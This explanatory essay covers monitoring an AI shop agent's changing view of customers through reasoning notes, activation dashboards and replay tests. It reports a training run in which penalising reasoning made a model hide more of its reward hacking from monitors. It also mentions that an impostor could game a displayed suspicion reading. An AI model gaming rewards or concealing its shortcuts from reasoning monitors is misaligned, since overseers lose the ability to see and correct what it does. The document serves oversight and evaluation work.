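Many models write out their reasoning before they act. The shop's agent might note that a customer seems to be testing stolen cards and then ask for identification. Such notes show a reviewer what role the agent assigned and why, which a count of refusals does not. The operator could give the agent the same requests each month and compare how often these notes appear.

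A model can act on something without mentioning it, and training can make this more common. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives evidence from a small training run that wasn't part of any production model. A penalty for reward hacking, which means getting a good score by a shortcut instead of doing the task, had accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. During training, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent, but features of the model's solutions associated with hacking became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of hacks also grew by 26%, the number of unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled.

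In a comparable run where the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed about the same, so the penalty was probably what suppressed them. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives this as an example of why Google doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures and adds that Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning.

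The experiment was about shortcuts, but a company could easily make the same mistake with role assignments. If customers complained about seeing themselves described as possible fraudsters, the company might train the agent to stop writing such descriptions. The agent could then keep demanding identification from the same people without giving a reason. It would be safer to hide the notes from customers but keep them available to reviewers.

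Even without a penalty, missing notes are weak evidence that nothing has changed, since 11.2% of the hacks were silent at the start. A rise in notes about attackers can also have an innocent cause, such as more attacks that month. Reasoning is most useful when read alongside the agent's responses to the fixed requests. If refusals rise and the notes start to mention suspicion, an operator has a good idea of where to look. If the notes don't change, the operator still can't conclude that the agent's view of the user stayed the same.

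### Showing the readings to people

Someone has to notice and understand a change in these readings. *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2026) tested whether a display helps ordinary users follow a chatbot's shifting behavior. The researchers recruited 246 adults in the United States and calculated readings of six traits, including empathy, toxicity and sycophancy, from the activations of Llama 3.1 8B.

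All participants first chatted with a chatbot for ten minutes without a display. In a second ten-minute session, 81 people had no display and 85 saw a chart based only on the chatbot's instructions. The other 80 saw a chart that changed after every message, with a history of each trait and a cue marking the biggest change. Participants then rated each trait, and the researchers compared these ratings with the average readings over the conversation.

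Both displays helped a little. Participants who saw either one made errors about 0.36 standard deviations smaller than those who saw neither, and errors were 0.32 standard deviations smaller with the changing chart than with the fixed one. Only participants without a display became more confident that they could predict the chatbot.

The researchers scored people against the same kind of readings that the display showed, so scores may have improved partly because people believed the display. One participant ignored the changing chart and gave the chatbot the highest possible rating for empathy because its replies were kind, although the empathy reading had been negative throughout. The researchers treat this as the participant's error, but the reading could have been wrong. The changing chart also had no clear advantage over the fixed one when the researchers compared ratings with the chatbot's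 final state, which is arguably the most relevant comparison for drift.

The display tracked the model's own traits, not its view of the user. The result suggests that people without technical training can use a changing reading of a model's internals, and that seeing one can restrain overconfidence. Separate tests would be needed to show whether a reading of someone's role is accurate. The dashboard by Chen and colleagues did show the model's view of the user. *Inside the Black Box* (Weaver, 2025) reports that seven of the 19 students who tried it said it made the system more transparent, while some users felt surveilled. The study didn't test whether they could spot drift.

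In the shop, it might be better to show role readings to Maria or a reviewer than to everyone who writes in. An honest customer could use the display to correct a mistake, but an impostor could watch the "attacker" reading and change tactics until it fell. Participants at a Harvard workshop that discussed the dashboard worried about this kind of misuse.

### What to do after an alarm

An alarm is a reason to investigate the agent, and it shouldn't count as evidence against the person. If the agent has become more suspicious of a customer, a human can take over the conversation while ordinary service continues. If it has become too trusting, the operator should pause payments and the release of private information until Maria confirms them.

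The operator should save the conversation, the agent's memory and the model version, then replay the request with one thing changed at a time:

| Change | Likely cause if the earlier treatment returns |
|---|---|
| Start a new conversation but keep the memory | The conversation so far |
| Keep the conversation but remove the stored notes | Memory |
| Keep both but use the previous model | The update |

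The operator needs to repeat each replay many times because the agent's answers vary. Two causes can also work together, as when a new model gives more weight to an old note. The operator can't run the last test if the supplier has withdrawn the previous model, so it should save the results of its fixed requests before every update.

A reviewer who doesn't know what role the agent assigned should examine what the customer wrote and did. If the customer has started using stolen cards, the new role is correct. If she has done nothing to justify it, the operator can restart the conversation, correct the note or go back to the earlier model. The operator should also undo any restrictions, tell her what happened, and keep the agent's mistaken suspicion out of memory and training data.

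This procedure is also a proposal, adapted from the way a bank can trace a change in its fraud scores. It depends on an alarm going off, so the operator should also review a random sample of cases that raised no alarm. If reviewers check 300 of these cases and find no mistakes, the true rate of mistakes in that group is probably below 1%.
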